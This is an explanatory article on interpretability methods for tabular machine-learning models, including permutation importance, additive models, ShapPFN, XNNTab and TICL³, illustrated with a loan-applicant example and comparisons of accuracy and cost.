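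Most of the computing time goes to the predictions themselves. *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models*, a blog post based on work by Rundel and colleagues, computed permutation importance for TabICL on a table with 700 training rows and 300 test rows, which took 104 seconds on a laptop. Shuffling each column five times required 26 times as many predictions as testing the model once. With TabICL, LOCO took about as long as permutation importance, but with a random forest it took about ten times as long.

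The network processes the past applicants again at every call, so analysts can save time by submitting the original and shuffled test rows together. TabPFN-3 can also store its results for the past applicants, which according to Prior Labs makes computing SHAP values up to 120 times faster. The stored results help with methods that change only the new applicant's values, but LOCO changes every row of the table, so the network has to process the past applicants again.

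Like the retraining tests on Adult, LOCO measures how well a network predicts when trained without income, which a bank needs to know before it stops collecting that data. Permutation importance measures how much the current predictions depend on income, which matters more to an auditor.

Extracting attention maps from these models also takes extra time and memory. Fast implementations of attention never store the full grid of weights, so the TD Bank researchers had to use a slower one, whose memory requirements limited them to tables much smaller than the largest that TabPFN v2 supports. Networks such as ShapPFN instead output the effect of each column along with the prediction.

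## Networks built to show the effect of each column

LIME, SHAP and attention scores are usually used to explain a network after it has been trained, and each can misrepresent what the network does. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making important decisions should avoid this risk by using models that are interpretable by design. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) makes the same argument for high-stakes decisions based on tabular data.

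If the bank's model computes our nurse's risk by adding up one number per column, those numbers are part of the prediction. But designs differ in how much of the computation the numbers cover, and researchers still have to test whatever they leave out.

### One curve per column

An additive model adds a constant and one score for each column. The score f_j(x_j) depends only on the value x_j in column j, so the bank can draw it as a curve, or as a list of scores for a categorical column such as job type. For a yes-or-no target such as default, *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) equates the sum with the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) trains a small neural network for each column. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) build the curves from trees that each use one column.

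Suppose the constant is −1.5 and the nurse's four terms are +0.2 for age, +0.1 for income, −0.6 for job type and +0.4 for debt. Her log odds of default are then −1.4, a probability of 20%. Without the 0.4 for debt, the probability would be 14%. For an applicant whose constant and other terms add up to −0.4, the same 0.4 raises the probability from 40% to 50%. The curves therefore show a column's exact effect on the log odds, but its effect on the probability depends on the other columns.

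Curves can also expose errors in a table. Chang and colleagues trained additive models to predict deaths in intensive care. One column measured how well oxygen passes from the air into a patient's blood, and the EBM's curve for it dropped sharply at 332. Doctors usually don't take this measurement in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, which was 332. A single importance score for the column would not have revealed this. A model restricted to smooth curves missed the drop and underestimated the risk for patients with nearby values.

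### What the curves hide

An additive model can't represent an interaction. For the earlier table with independent columns and the target *a* × *b*, the best additive fit is *a*/2 + *b*/2 − 1/4, which predicts 0.75 when the target is 1 and either 0.25 or −0.25 when it is 0. If the target is 1 only when exactly one of the columns is 1, the best fit is 0.5 for every row, so both curves are flat even though the two columns determine the target.

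In both cases the curves describe the model correctly, but the model misrepresents the table. The bank can detect this by measuring the prediction error. That would not reveal an unfaithful explanation of an ordinary network, because the explanation doesn't affect the network's accuracy.

One remedy is to add a term for each pair of columns, which the bank can draw as a heat map. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) found that pairs were enough to match or beat black-box models on six of seven datasets, including some image datasets. Our loan table has only six pairs, so a loan officer could inspect them all. Inspecting every pair becomes impractical with many columns, and *Neural Additive Models* warns that interactions may make a model harder to understand.

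When columns are correlated, models with similar accuracy can show different effects for the same column. Chang and colleagues trained two versions of an EBM on COMPAS, the table of criminal defendants. The standard version takes the columns in turn, while the other always picks the most useful column next. Their prediction errors were nearly equal (0.586 and 0.589), but the standard version showed a clear effect of race and the other showed almost none. A flat curve for race therefore doesn't show that the predictions are free of racial bias, because related columns can carry the same information.

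The curves may also be hard to read. *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models* (2024) compared three additive models on the same data and found the neural network's curves so uneven that it questioned how interpretable they were. An auditor should therefore train several additive models and check which patterns in the curves appear across them.

### Curves alongside attention

*Interpretable Additive Tabular Transformer Networks* (Thielmann, Reuter and colleagues, 2024) describes NATT, a network that puts a transformer inside an additive model. NATT uses transformer representations for categorical columns, according to *nampy*, a software package that implements it. In the loan table, age, income and debt would each have a curve. Job type is the only categorical column, so attention would have no other column to combine it with.

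In a table with more categorical columns, attention could combine job type with region, for example. The package's documentation recommends using the transformer for such interactions. The prediction would then include a joint score for the two columns, and the bank would need an additional rule to divide that score between them. The package can plot both the curves and the attention weights, but only the curves show amounts that the model adds to its prediction.

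*Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken, 2026) adapts a tabular transformer to identify the marginal effect of each column, meaning its effect separate from the others. The aim was to keep the accuracy that strictly additive models often lose.

Combining curves with a flexible network raises a difficulty. Suppose a model computes

f(x) = Σ f_j(x_j) + h(x)

where h can be any function of the whole row. We could subtract any amount from the debt curve and add it to h without changing a single prediction. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine the curves, so the design or the training has to. The 2026 paper gives theoretical reasons why its model can identify the effects accurately, and reports experiments in which it found them even when the columns interacted in complex ways.

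Even a correctly identified marginal effect may not describe any particular applicant. In the earlier formula y = a·b + c, raising *a* adds 0.5 to *y* on average, but 0 or 1 for any one row, depending on *b*.

Thielmann and colleagues report that NATT performed on par with state-of-the-art methods for tables and better than other interpretable models, and that the 2026 model can match black-box models. Plain additive models already come close to an ordinary tabular transformer, however. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared average accuracy on four collections of tables, with at most 1,600 training rows per table:

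| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | 0.827 | 0.859 | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| EBM | 0.840 | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.825 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.836 | 0.860 | 0.783 | 0.813 |
| TabICL v2 | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.830 | 0.839 |

The neural additive model was within one percentage point of FT-Transformer on all four. TabICL v2 beat the neural additive model by 2.1 to 5.6 points. The comparison doesn't include either of Thielmann's models, but it suggests that matching FT-Transformer is no longer enough to match the best tabular models.

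### Shapley values as part of the prediction

Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, built explanations into a pretrained network called ShapPFN. Like TabPFN, it alternates between attention across columns and attention across rows. It then computes a base score from the past applicants' outcome tokens, which is the same for every new applicant, and turns each of the nurse's column tokens into a contribution φ_j. Her prediction, before conversion to a probability, is

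f(x) = base + Σ φ_j(x)

Each contribution in this network depends on the whole row, because attention has already mixed the columns, so the network only resembles an additive model. Income's contribution can change when debt changes, so the bank can't draw it as one curve. The network can therefore represent interactions, but its guarantee is weaker than an additive model's. If two contributions have to add up to 1, they could be 0.5 and 0.5, or 10 and −9, and the prediction would be the same.

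Sena and Azevedo use an extra penalty during training to push the contributions towards Shapley values:

1. Compute the base score and the contributions for a row.
2. Choose a random set of columns to keep, and fill in the others with values from randomly chosen rows.
3. Average the network's predictions for these altered rows.
4. Penalise the squared difference between this average and the base score plus the contributions of the kept columns, using KernelSHAP's weights.

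Suppose the base score is −1.5 and the nurse's contributions are 0.1 for income and 0.4 for debt. When only those two columns are fixed at the nurse's values, the network's average prediction should be −1.0. If the average is −0.8, the squared error is 0.04. This procedure targets marginal Shapley values, so it also depends on predictions for unrealistic applicants.

They compared the contributions with KernelSHAP on 14 tables, and repeated the comparison for a network trained without the penalty:

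| Training | R² | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 0.963 | 0.987 | 0.954 |
| Without it | 0.179 | 0.750 | 0.687 |

The contributions add up to the prediction in both networks, but they are close to Shapley values only in the network trained with the penalty. The agreement therefore comes from training and could fail on a new table.

ShapPFN could fail particularly on tables with many columns. Sena and Azevedo trained it on artificial tables with two to five input columns, and compared it with KernelSHAP only on tables with few columns because KernelSHAP was too slow on the others. The rank correlation between the two methods was lowest, at 0.848, on a table of tic-tac-toe positions, where the outcome depends on combinations of three squares.

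Explaining 50 rows took an average of 0.06 seconds, against 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. These averages exaggerate the typical difference because three of the 14 tables account for almost nine-tenths of KernelSHAP's total time. The speedup ranged from about 88 times to about 50,000 times, with a geometric mean of 1,364.

The penalty didn't reduce accuracy. ShapPFN's average AUC was 0.848, the same as that of a similar network without built-in explanations, although pretraining took about 50 minutes instead of four. TabPFN v2 scored 0.872. Both smaller networks have only three layers, so the penalty might still reduce accuracy in a full-sized model.

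Eisenberg and colleagues point out that the transformer still computes each contribution. The bank learns that debt added 0.4 to the nurse's score, but gets no rule explaining how the network arrived at 0.4.

### A sum of labelled components

The network that Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTab*, designed adds up learned components instead of columns. A component can combine several columns, so a sum of components can include interactions. They train the network in four steps:

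1. Train an ordinary fully connected network, whose last hidden layer represents each row as a vector h.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites h as a combination of components while keeping many of them at or near zero. It computes the components as s = ReLU(Mh + b) and reconstructs h as Mᵀs, where M is a learned matrix and b a learned vector.
3. Retrain the output weights W to predict from the reconstruction.
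4. Multiply the last two linear steps together, which gives W′ = WMᵀ.

The class scores are then W′s, so each component contributes its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. Researchers first used sparse autoencoders of this kind on language models, to look for components with a single meaning. Elhadri and colleagues assume the same approach works for tables.

A component's label is a short rule, chosen to select only rows from the group of training rows that activate the component most strongly. On the Adult census table, one component's rule describes unmarried people with an education level below 13 and a capital gain of at most 8,028 dollars. It covers 76% of the people who strongly activate that component. Another rule describes women aged 18 or under who work at most 24 hours a week, but it covers only 24% of its group and doesn't explain why the rest activate the component.

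The design guarantees that the components' contributions add up to the prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that the labels are accurate. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that they learn the rules after training and can't find one for every component. Components without a rule still affect the prediction, and so do activations too weak to count towards a label. Their first paper on the network, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), found that raising the activation threshold on the Adult dataset made the rules cover more of each group but left fewer components with a rule. A more direct test of a label would be to change a person's record so that the rule no longer applies, and check whether the component's activation falls.

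The explanations can also be long. On average, 28.7 of the 64 components are active for each person in Adult, and 115 of 175 for each row in a table about forests. Some overlap heavily. Three of the Adult rules describe unmarried people with less education, with upper age limits of about 38, 35 and 32. To see how age affects a prediction, a reader would have to combine these components with any others that involve age.

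XNNTab performs about as well as the network it starts from. Its F1 score on Adult was 0.795, against 0.796 for the original network, 0.787 for a decision tree and 0.815 for XGBoost. On the forest table, its F1 score was 0.878, slightly above the original network's 0.870 but well below XGBoost's 0.942. Its accuracy on Adult was 85.0%, compared with a published 85.9% for FT-Transformer, although the two figures come from different training procedures.

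### Exact contributions with little information

Eisenberg and colleagues' own method, TICL³, produces a linear formula for each applicant. It first fits one linear model to TabICL v2's predictions for the whole table. For each new applicant, it then finds up to 400 past applicants with similar hidden vectors and fits a second linear model to the errors that remain. The formula's coefficients are the sums of the two models' coefficients. A column's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

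TICL³ came within 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points of TabICL v2's accuracy on the four collections. Its column contributions account exactly for the linear score, but they leave out how each column affected the choice of similar applicants and the coefficients. A column with a coefficient of zero can therefore still change the prediction. In a faster variant, every coefficient for the predicted class was zero for 43.8% of the real cases tested, so the explanation was exact but contained no information about the columns.

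Eisenberg and colleagues also tested whether the coefficients identified the right columns in four artificial tasks where they knew which columns determined the target. TICL³'s F1 score averaged 0.54. LIME, applied to TabICL v2, averaged 0.71 and did better on all four tasks, though only slightly on one. They present the LIME figures for reference, because LIME's scores don't determine any prediction. That gives an auditor a good reason to prefer TICL³'s coefficients, but a biologist looking for the genes behind a disease might learn more from LIME.
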